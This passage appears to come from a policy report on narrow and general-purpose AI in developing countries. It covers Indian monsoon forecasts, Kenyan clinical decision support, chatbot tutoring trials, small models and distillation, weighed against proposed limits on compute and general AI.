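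For this one task, the best products can match an experienced reader, so they come close to Thurber's functional equivalence. A country can therefore screen many more people without first training radiologists to read all the X-rays. It still needs radiologists for other work, such as reading brain scans. It also needs X-ray machines and people to operate them, electricity, laboratory tests and months of drugs for each patient. If a programme can already diagnose more patients than it can treat, better screening won't save many lives.

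### How an AI model forecasts the weather

Much of India's farming depends on a single rainy season of about four months. Farmers want to plant when the monsoon arrives, but the first showers can be misleading. If a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die.

Conventional forecasts use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Many poorer countries can't afford this. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in some cases, their forecasts for the next day have been worse than rich countries' forecasts for a week ahead. AI weather models need far less computing power to run, and several are free to download.

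Most of these models learn from ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of the world's past weather. During training, the model receives the weather at one moment and predicts the weather about six hours later. Its developers then adjust its parameters to reduce the error, which in simplified form is:

*error = size of the difference between (actual weather six hours later) and (model's prediction from the weather now)*

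The model starts with today's weather, predicts the next six hours and uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. A 30-day forecast takes 120 of these steps. Errors build up, so the model can't reliably predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month. The monsoon's arrival is somewhat easier to predict because it is part of a much larger change in winds and rainfall.

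### India's forecasts in 2025

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, mostly by text message. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* how their team produced the forecasts by combining two AI models with 124 years of Indian rainfall records. Google built one of the models, NeuralGCM, by adding neural networks to a conventional physics model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained the other, AIFS, entirely on data.

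The researchers defined the start of the monsoon as the first five-day wet spell with a typical amount of rain for the area, provided that no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. This definition matters to farmers because it excludes misleading early showers.

They also wanted each forecast to tell farmers something they didn't already know. In one region, the historical chance that the rains would begin in the week after 26 June was 9 per cent. But a farmer who reaches 26 June without rain knows that all the earlier dates are now impossible, so the chance for the coming week rises to 42 per cent. The calculation is:

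*chance for next week = (share of years when the rains start that week) ÷ (share of years when they start after today)*

These figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21.4 per cent of years, since 9 ÷ 21.4 is 42 per cent. Anyone with old rainfall records could make this estimate without AI, so Aitken and colleagues used it as the standard for the AI models to beat.

More than a week ahead, the combined forecast reliably beat the simple estimate, but the AI models on their own did not. The researchers compared them using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. For example, a 70 per cent forecast that comes true scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. For the coming week, the combined forecast scored about 15 per cent better than the simple estimate. Its advantage shrank for later weeks but lasted through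 the fourth.

These figures are for 2000 to 2024, and the AI models were trained on many of those years. But the combined forecast also beat the simple estimate for 1965 to 1978, which neither model was trained on, though by less and only up to three weeks ahead.

The 2025 season was a harder test. The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. Both AI models had predicted the pause in forecasts starting on 20 May. Farmers who relied on the early arrival in the south could easily have planted too soon.

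The delivery went less smoothly. The forecasts covered squares about 200 kilometres across, and the rains can arrive at quite different times within one square. In seven of these squares, the monsoon had already started, by the researchers' definition, before any forecast went out.

### The 2026 season

In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI monsoon forecasts for 3,196 blocks (administrative areas smaller than a district) in 15 states and one union territory. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the system combines conventional weather models with AI and issues updated forecasts every Wednesday, covering up to four weeks ahead. India's earth sciences minister put the margin of error at around four days, according to Outlook Business.

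Forecasters expected the monsoon to reach the southern state of Kerala on 26 May that year, five days earlier than usual. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) report in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* that it was delayed, that the rains in June were erratic, and that farmers still lacked good local advice. The Kerala forecast was separate from the block forecasts, so its error doesn't show that the new system failed. Nobody appears to have published an assessment of the block forecasts' accuracy.

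### Whether forecasts help farmers

Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* claims that the 2025 programme helped farmers to adjust their planting. That is plausible, but the best evidence comes from an earlier trial of a different forecast, reported in *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024). That forecast, from Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, uses statistics to identify a "tipping point" before the rains and comes out about 40 days ahead. The trial therefore measured the value of an accurate forecast, whether or not AI produces it.

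The researchers randomly divided 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana into three groups. They gave the forecast to 497 households in 100 villages and crop insurance to 248 households in 50 villages. Another 495 households in 100 villages received neither. Before telling anyone the forecast, they asked farmers when they expected the monsoon, and they returned after the harvest to see what had changed.

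Some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others, so the same forecast was bad news for those who expected an early monsoon and good news for those who expected a late one. The table shows results from J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, comparing farmers who received the forecast with those who had similar expectations but received none.

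| | Rains later than expected | Rains earlier than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Land under cultivation | 22% less | 21% more |
| Crops | 31% less likely to add a new crop | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop |
| Running a non-farm business | 42% more | 35% less |
| Farm profits | $341 lower | $493 higher |

Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast didn't change what they planted. This is strong evidence that people understood the message and acted on it. The figures for profits and businesses are much less certain, partly because severe floods disrupted the season.

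Lower farm profits don't necessarily mean that the forecast hurt the farmers who received bad news, because they could spend less on a poor season and earn money elsewhere. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the trial, reports that these farmers halved their debts and increased their net savings by more than $560. Insurance, by contrast, encouraged the overly optimistic farmers to invest more, even though the forecast would have given them reason to invest less.

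Across all households that received the forecast, an overall measure of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Food consumption rose by 7 per cent, or about 93 cents per person a month, from $13.22. J-PAL notes that the welfare gain was slightly more than half that of a large irrigation scheme, at a fraction of the cost. But in the 2024 version of the research, changes in consumption among farmers who received good or bad news were small and statistically insignificant, so the gains in welfare are less certain than the changes in planting.

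The trial also took place in a year when the forecast was right, so it can't show how much money farmers could lose by trusting a wrong one. In tests on the past 50 years, the forecast was right about 73 per cent of the time. Even a correct forecast can only help farmers limit their losses from a late monsoon, because the season is still shorter. J-PAL cites an estimate that a monsoon three weeks late cuts rice yields by 2 to 3.4 per cent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 per cent.

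### What the forecasts rely on

AI lets a country's weather service leapfrog to good forecasts without owning a supercomputer. But the AI still depends on older technology elsewhere. Every forecast needs an accurate picture of current weather around the world. In 2025, this came from American and European weather centres, which use satellites, weather stations and conventional models. ERA5, the dataset most of the AI models were trained on, also relies on a conventional weather model. If rich countries stopped paying for these systems, the AI forecasts would get worse in India too.

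India also had unusually good rainfall records. Countries with fewer records could probably still use the method, since Aitken and colleagues found that the combined forecast lost little accuracy with fewer years of data.

Farmers then had to receive the forecast, understand it and believe it. In Telangana, fewer than 10 per cent had been getting weather information from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers. Burlig and colleagues worked with ICRISAT, a respected agricultural research institute based in Hyderabad, so that farmers would take the forecast seriously. For the 2025 programme, the non-profit Precision Development (2025) wrote the text messages and tested them with farmers. Even then, a farmer who learns that the season will be long needs enough land, seed, fertiliser and credit to take advantage of it.

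### How much computing these systems need

The MIRI draft would require permission for training that uses more than 10^22 operations, and both kinds of system probably used less. The estimates below are rough because they rest on assumptions about how the developers trained the models.

At least some TB software uses a convolutional neural network, a type of image model that learns to recognise small patterns and combine them into larger ones. One example is the Chinese product in *A prospective multicenter clinical research study validating the effectiveness and safety*. Suppose that such a network needs 10^11 operations to read a detailed X-ray, and three times as many to learn from it. If its developers train it on 5 million X-rays and go through the whole set 50 times, the total is:

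*3 × 10^11 × 5,000,000 × 50 = 7.5 × 10^19 operations*

This is less than a hundredth of the MIRI limit. The 16 H100 chips that the draft would leave unmonitored could do it in about 80 minutes at the speed assumed in the previous section.

For a weather model such as AIFS, one can adapt the rule of thumb for language models by counting points on a map of the world instead of words. AIFS learned from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, or about 64,000 moments at six-hour intervals. Assuming 250 million parameters, 40,000 map points and 100 passes through the data, the total is:

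*6 × 250,000,000 × 40,000 × 64,000 × 100 = 3.8 × 10^20 operations*

The true figure could be much higher, because this formula leaves out some of the computation in weather models. If training instead used 64 A100 chips (the generation before the H100) for a week at 40 per cent of their top speed, it would take about 5 × 10^21 operations. That is half the MIRI limit, so a larger successor might need permission or an exemption. Both estimates are far below Aguirre's cap of 10^27.

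India didn't have to train either weather model itself. Aitken and colleagues' formula for combining the models' forecasts with the rainfall records has only about 150 adjustable numbers, which an ordinary laptop could calculate.

The X-ray software and the monsoon forecasting models were trained on X-rays and weather data, so they could have done their main jobs just as well if nobody had built general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. But they did benefit from broader AI research. AIFS, for example, uses a version of the transformer, which researchers originally developed for translation. A ban that restricted research on general-purpose models could therefore slow future improvements in narrow AI, even if it did not affect today's systems.

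## General-purpose models in Kenyan clinics and businesses and Nigerian schools

Software that reads chest X-rays helps once a health worker has decided to order one. In a small clinic, the harder step is often the earlier one of working out what is causing a patient's fever or headache. Researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and Sierra Leone have tested general-purpose models on open-ended problems like this, and on teaching and business advice. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would end these uses. The trials suggest that health workers would lose a useful second opinion and some pupils would lose a good tutor. They haven't shown that the models make patients healthier or the average small business more profitable.

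### One clinician, any complaint

Clinical officers provide most of Kenya's primary care. They have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and they treat whoever comes in. At Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, a team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

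Penda's patients have a wide range of health problems. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues give the diagnoses of 9,347 trial patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. About 60 per cent had a fever or an infection, 28 per cent had a stomach or bowel problem, and 13 per cent had a neurological or psychiatric one. Many had more than one diagnosis, and nearly a quarter were under five.

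Penda first tried narrower software. In 2019 and 2020, it added decision trees to its electronic records to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, Penda's clinicians were following national guidelines more than 90 per cent of the time, up from a national baseline of 40 per cent. Penda was making other improvements too, so the software doesn't account for the whole increase. But clinicians still missed parts of patients' histories and made wrong diagnoses, because nobody had written rules for most of the situations they met in a day.

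### How AI Consult checks a clinician's notes

Penda then built AI Consult, which uses a language model to look for mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic. It works like this:

1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on to the next part.
2. The software sends the record so far to the model. It adds a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems.
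3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green means no concern, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge.
4. The clinician decides whether to change anything. If they do, the software checks the record again.

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Penda gave it instructions but no extra medical training, and so could switch to another general-purpose model at any time.

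Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, though their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

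The researchers report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. Together, these give the approximate error rate without AI:

*error rate without AI = (1 ÷ visits needed to prevent one error) ÷ relative reduction*

For treatment, this is (1 ÷ 13.9) ÷ 0.127, or about 57 per cent. The table shows the results for the main part of the study, which began in March.

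| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

These are useful improvements, but the doctors still found a treatment error in about half the visits where clinicians had AI Consult. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, which makes the error rates uncertain but wouldn't by itself favour either group.

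OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors and employed several of the researchers. This is a reason to want independent evidence, which now exists.

The software also needed a lot of help from people. During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as clinicians who never saw them, and made only about 4 per cent fewer treatment errors. Penda then made the software faster, appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues and showed everyone how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 per cent, against 40 per cent among clinicians who did not see the warnings.

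### Whether patients got better

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8 per cent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for only about 39 per cent of visits.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the later trial to settle the question. It ran from April to July 2025 at all 16 clinics, again with GPT-4o, and followed patients for 14 days. Experts judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had died or still had symptoms.

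Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups saw patients at a different mix of clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. But the margin of error was 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit. Per 1,000 patients, the plausible range was 13 fewer failures to one more.

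A large effect on short-term outcomes is therefore unlikely, and a small one would be hard to detect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting one would take a trial of about 139,000 people, more than 14 times as many as this one. Most of Penda's patients recover anyway, and its clinics already had regular audits. AI could make more difference in a worse clinic, though staff there might also find it harder to use.

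The trial did confirm that clinicians with AI wrote better notes, and a panel of Kenyan doctors judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often than those of clinicians without it. The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the model's serious warnings and rated 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases.

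The model cost 4 cents per patient, so covering all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year would cost about $16,000, not counting computers, the records system or the staff who run it. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, although clinicians prescribed them to feverish patients about as often as before.

Better notes don't always mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested a language model at two clinics in Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from the model. Doctors at the clinics examined the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which had AI help. Other doctors judged some of the plans from the notes alone.

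The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. This casts some doubt on the error reductions at Penda, where the doctors also worked from notes. With AI, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

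### Whether specialised medical AI could do the same job

A simple rule about infants' heart rates could have raised the alert that Njeri received. But it is hard to write such a rule for every combination of age, symptoms, test results and drugs, and to decide which alerts deserve a busy clinician's attention.

Combining many narrow tools has a similar problem. Software that recognises heart murmurs would have been no use to Njeri until she thought of listening to the boy's heart. A clinic could run several such tools automatically on every record, but someone would have to build each one, and rare conditions would probably come last. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that many frontline health workers have no medical records, and so no data to train their own system. A model that works without special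 training avoids that problem, although someone still has to describe the patient to it.

A language model specialised in medicine might come closer to functional equivalence. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. A later version, in *Nature Medicine*, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the general-purpose models scored 77 to 88 per cent on realistic medical conversations and the specialised products 61 to 63 per cent.

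The comparison is contested. Spichak, who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, found little independent evidence on whether either type improves patients' health. The result still shows that specialising in medicine doesn't guarantee better medical advice. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, both specialised products are also built on language models. A strict narrow-AI rule might therefore ban them too.

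### English lessons in Benin City

In June and July 2024, the World Bank ran an after-school programme at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, the capital of Nigeria's Edo State. Pupils, typically aged 15, could attend two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher kept them on task and gave them opening prompts on topics from the English curriculum. These prompts instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor and help pupils find answers for themselves.

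De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, held a lottery among pupils who wanted to take part. They estimated the programme's effect with this equation, in words:

*final score = constant + b × (won a place) + c × (earlier exam score) + school effect + error*

The coefficient *b* measures how much better the winners did, whether or not they attended every session. It was 0.31 standard deviations for the whole test, which covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. For English, the main subject, it was 0.24, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in their ordinary end-of-year English exam.

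The researchers equate the six-week gain in English with a year and a half of normal schooling. This implies that pupils normally gain only about 0.16 standard deviations a year (0.24 ÷ 1.5), so the comparison reflects how little they learn in ordinary lessons as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect.

Many pupils also missed the final test, including 36 per cent of those who had won a place and 50 per cent of those who had not. This could distort the result if different kinds of pupils dropped out of each group. De Simone and colleagues checked by removing the best or worst scorers from the group with more test-takers until the groups were comparable, and the effect stayed positive. But leaving out the largest school halved the effect on the whole test, to 0.16.

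The biggest difficulty is the extra teaching time. The programme offered 18 hours of extra English, and pupils who won a place attended 72 per cent of sessions on average, or about 13 hours. The others got nothing extra. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher explains the gains, because human tutoring usually does little in groups of about 30. Their doubt is reasonable, but the pupils also had carefully planned lessons and time to practise. The researchers recommend a trial in which teachers tutor pupils without the technology.

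Narrower software can teach too. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used adaptive software, which chooses exercises to suit each pupil's level. Over four and a half months, it raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. The Hindi gain is about the same as the English gain in Benin City, though the Indian programme took three times as long and the tests were different. Adaptive software needs a large bank of questions sorted by difficulty, and schools often have to pay for it. A general-purpose chatbot can make up exercises on any topic and discuss a pupil's answer, but it can also do the pupil's work. A trial in Turkey found that pupils who relied on a chatbot in this way could learn less in the long run.

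### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

A newer trial avoided the problem of extra time by using AI during normal lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone between October and December 2025. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned half the classes at each school to use Gemini's tutoring feature in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The pupils started with Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished with Gemini 3.0 Pro, both much stronger than the GPT-4 version used in Benin City.

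The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Google makes Gemini, but an outside company wrote and ran the tests. All the teachers had the same training, so training can't explain the difference. However, the classes with Gemini also had tablets or computers and worked in pairs, which may have contributed to the higher scores.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation higher a pupil's starting score was. If the average effect applies to an average pupil, a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one a standard deviation below would gain only 0.06. In Benin City, too, stronger pupils and those from richer homes benefited more. A tutor that mainly helps the strongest pupils may still be worth having, but it does little for those who most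 need help.

Secondary-school maths is a limited subject with clear answers, so specialised software is more likely to replace a general-purpose model there than in Penda's clinics. No trial in Sierra Leone has compared the two.

### Business advice over WhatsApp

Running a small business is even less predictable than running a clinic. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested an AI adviser with 640 business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. Half could send questions to a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

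The owners asked how to hatch healthy chickens, motivate employees, change a restaurant menu and deal with bankruptcy. A specialised program could help with bookkeeping or prices, but no narrow system could easily cover all these topics. A general-purpose model's breadth should therefore have been most valuable here.

On average, though, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses already doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with AI, while those already doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

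Stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice. But the weaker ones were especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which can lose money in the wrong circumstances. The stronger ones picked advice that suited them, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or offering a new car-wash detergent. Owners had to judge for themselves which of the AI's many ideas were good, and those already struggling may have been worse at this.

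The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, and the median owner was 26 and had a college degree, so the sample wasn't typical of Kenya's poorest traders. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that 80 per cent had still never used ChatGPT or anything similar. On this evidence, the average owner would have lost little under a narrow-AI rule, which would have protected some owners from bad decisions.

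### How much stronger models would add

Companies have since replaced every model named in the trials. Current models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that GPT-4o made at Penda. A better business adviser might also ask about an owner's customers and costs before recommending a price cut.

Korom and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to AI in health care is now getting clinics to use models well, rather than the quality of the models. Their results support this, since coaching and faster software roughly tripled the reduction in treatment errors without a change of model. But their argument applies to an assistant that leaves every decision to a clinician. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who wasn't involved in the Penda trial, told Michigan Public that AI could eventually talk to patients itself, which might let clinics see many more people. An assistant that did this would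 need a more reliable model than GPT-4o.

A ban that left existing models in use would therefore let Penda keep AI Consult but might block the systems that could most help places with too few clinicians, while a rule allowing only narrow AI would block both.

### Local conditions and local languages

Language models learn mainly from text written in rich countries. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this may leave the models poorly suited to the diseases, record-keeping and resources of poorer countries. Developers can partly correct for this by giving a model instructions about local conditions. Penda's instructions listed the tests its clinics could offer, and Otis and colleagues instructed their model to favour relatives and *chamas*, Kenya's informal savings groups, over venture capital as sources of funding.

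Languages with little written text are harder, but training one model on many languages together can help. The model uses the same parameters for all of them, so it can apply what it learned in one language to another. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of English articles about malaria but very little Hausa text. It needs enough Hausa to learn how the language works and which words match which ideas, but it doesn't have to relearn that malaria causes fever. Transfer can work even better between related languages, because they share vocabulary and grammar.

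This transfer has limits, because models are generally weaker in languages with little training text, and a small model trained on too many languages can get worse at each of them. A mistranslated dose could also be dangerous if nobody checking the system speaks the language. The trials in this section don't test any of this well, since the pupils in Benin City were practising English, the language with the most training text.

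A model can benefit from transfer without being able to do every kind of task. A system that only translates can also learn from many languages at once, and a narrow-AI rule could allow such a system. A nurse could use it to talk to a patient, but it wouldn't suggest a diagnosis.

### Using models to study health care

General-purpose models also did some of the research at Penda. Korom and colleagues had two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes from all the visits, whereas 108 doctors could rate only a sample. On patients' histories, GPT-4.1's rating was within one point of a doctor's on a five-point scale 87 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for two doctors.

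AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 21.5 per cent according to GPT-4.1's ratings, but by 12.7 per cent according to the doctors' ratings. GPT-4.1 may have been more consistent than the doctors, or it may have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape. A health ministry that can't afford a large panel of doctors could still use a model to look for clinics with unusually poor records. It would also need doctors to examine some patients, because the doctors who did so in the Nigerian study saw little of the improvement that appeared in the notes.

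## Small AI models and their dependence on large ones

The chatbots in those trials ran on large models from American companies. The World Bank thinks poorer countries can gain most from what it calls small AI, meaning cheap tools that suit local needs and work even where electricity, internet access and skills are scarce. This is the closest thing in development policy to leapfrogging with AI. A ban on general AI would leave some of these tools unaffected. But developers make many small models from large ones, and small models get better and cheaper partly because of research that the MIRI draft would restrict.

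### The case for small AI

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Johannes Zutt of the World Bank called AI "a unique opportunity to leapfrog longstanding development challenges", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* (2026). His examples included farmers who identify pests with a phone and nurses who look up illnesses they rarely see. He added that some users may not have a smartphone, so they would need to ask questions aloud and listen to the answers.

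The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) projects that the biggest American AI companies will spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Very few countries can compete with that spending, but others can still adapt what those companies have built. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

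Some of the examples are impressive. Nuru, an offline app, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. In Ghana, pupils who practised maths by text message for an hour a week with a tutor called Rori gained nearly a year's learning in eight months, for about $5 each. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could use a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often.

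Other evidence is more limited. Cough Against TB, an Indian system that analyses the sound of a cough, reportedly detects nine in ten cases of tuberculosis. That figure means little without the share of healthy people the system wrongly flags, since a test that flagged everyone would detect every case. The World Bank also reports that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

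### Doubts about the leap

Wasif (2025), in *AI and the Global Majority*, questions whether AI will repeat the success of mobile phones. He reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued at a World Bank conference that AI will spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. People first saw electricity as a replacement for gas lamps, and its larger benefits came when factories electrified. Narayanan's view that poorer countries should work on using AI well, and not compete to build the biggest models, supports small AI, but his argument about slow adoption gives little reason to expect a quick leap.

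Institutions can also get in the way. At the Indian summit, the economist Ufuk Akcigit asked why emerging economies had lacked dynamic businesses before AI arrived. In some of them, he said, the size of the owner's family predicts a firm's size better than the firm's performance does. Iqbal Dhaliwal of J-PAL described a machine-learning system that helped Indian tax officials identify 55 per cent of fraudulent firms, up from 38 per cent. The system was cheap and effective, but officials refused to expand it because it took away their discretion, according to Digital Watch.

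The World Bank shares some of these doubts. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) quotes Gill's warning that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. In the most optimistic scenario the World Bank cites, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would catch up more slowly.

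### Small does not mean narrow

The World Bank calls a model "small" if it has few parameters, does only one task, or is large but easy to access from a cheap phone. Only a model that does one task is narrow AI.

| Kind of small AI | Example | Narrow? | Does it depend on a large model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task model trained on task data | Software that recognises crop diseases | Yes | Usually not |
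| Single-task model adapted from a larger one | A detector of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter | Yes | Yes, to make it |
| Small language model | A chatbot that runs on a laptop | No | Often, to make it |
| Large model reached by phone | A WhatsApp assistant for teachers | No | Yes, every time someone uses it |

Teachers in Sierra Leone have tried the last kind. Wasif reports that 95 per cent of them used WhatsApp every day but only 3 per cent searched the web for classroom materials, partly because mobile data was expensive. Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University and his team gave them a chatbot on WhatsApp that could write a lesson plan or explain immunisation to a fifth-grade class. A web search used about 2.5 megabytes of data, while an answer from the chatbot used less than one kilobyte. For the teacher, this is small AI, but it can answer questions on almost any subject, so a rule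 that allowed only narrow AI would probably ban it.

A good team can build a model for a single task with only modest computing power and the right data. Such a model is easier to test than a general-purpose one, and it can even beat a much larger model at that task. A ban would affect these single-task models less than other kinds of small AI. Small language models are harder to build, and developers usually start from a larger model that someone else has trained.

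### How distillation works

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A common version works like this:

1. Developers choose a capable teacher and a smaller student, which has usually learned from general text already.
2. They write or collect many questions and have the teacher answer them.
3. They throw out bad answers, such as maths solutions that reach the wrong result.
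4. They train the student to predict the remaining answers, one word or part of a word at a time.
5. They test the student on questions that it has not seen.

If developers can see the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next word, they can train the student to match those as well. They adjust its parameters to reduce:

*error = −(sum over all possible words of teacher's probability × ln(student's probability))*

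Suppose a sentence about a sick child could continue with "pneumonia", "malaria" or "flu", and the teacher gives these probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A student that gives them 40, 40 and 20 per cent has an error of 0.99. If it matches the teacher exactly, the error falls to 0.80, the lowest possible here. Reducing the error teaches the student that malaria is a plausible alternative, which it could not learn from one sentence that mentioned pneumonia.

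In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-documented case of this dependence in its paper on R1, a large model trained to reason through problems. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on a hard American school maths competition. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5 per cent, and one with 32 billion solved 72.6 per cent. GPT-4o, the general-purpose model that Penda used in its clinics, solved 9.3 per cent.

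The small student is much cheaper to run. R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill the memory of nine H100 chips, which would cost about $280,000 at 2025 prices. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter student takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. If the laptop draws 40 watts and produces ten tokens a second, generating a million tokens takes 28 hours and uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 17 cents. DeepSeek initially charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output.

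DeepSeek's researchers also tried to give the 32-billion-parameter model the same skill without a teacher, by letting it practise on problems and rewarding correct answers. It solved only 47 per cent. This suggests that a small model can learn a lot from a large one that would be hard to learn by itself. Somebody still has to build the large model, but it doesn't have to be the poorer countries that use small ones, much as Pakistanis didn't have to pay for the early years of solar power.

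### What a five-year freeze would cost

In late 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, according to the World Bank, a model with 3.8 billion could match it, and the price of using a model at that level had fallen from about $20 per million tokens to 7 cents. If progress had stopped in 2022, nobody could run a model that capable on a phone today.

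Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured this decline in cost for the research group Epoch AI. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, the cost falls to about 8 per cent of its original level in a year (0.53^4), or about 13-fold.

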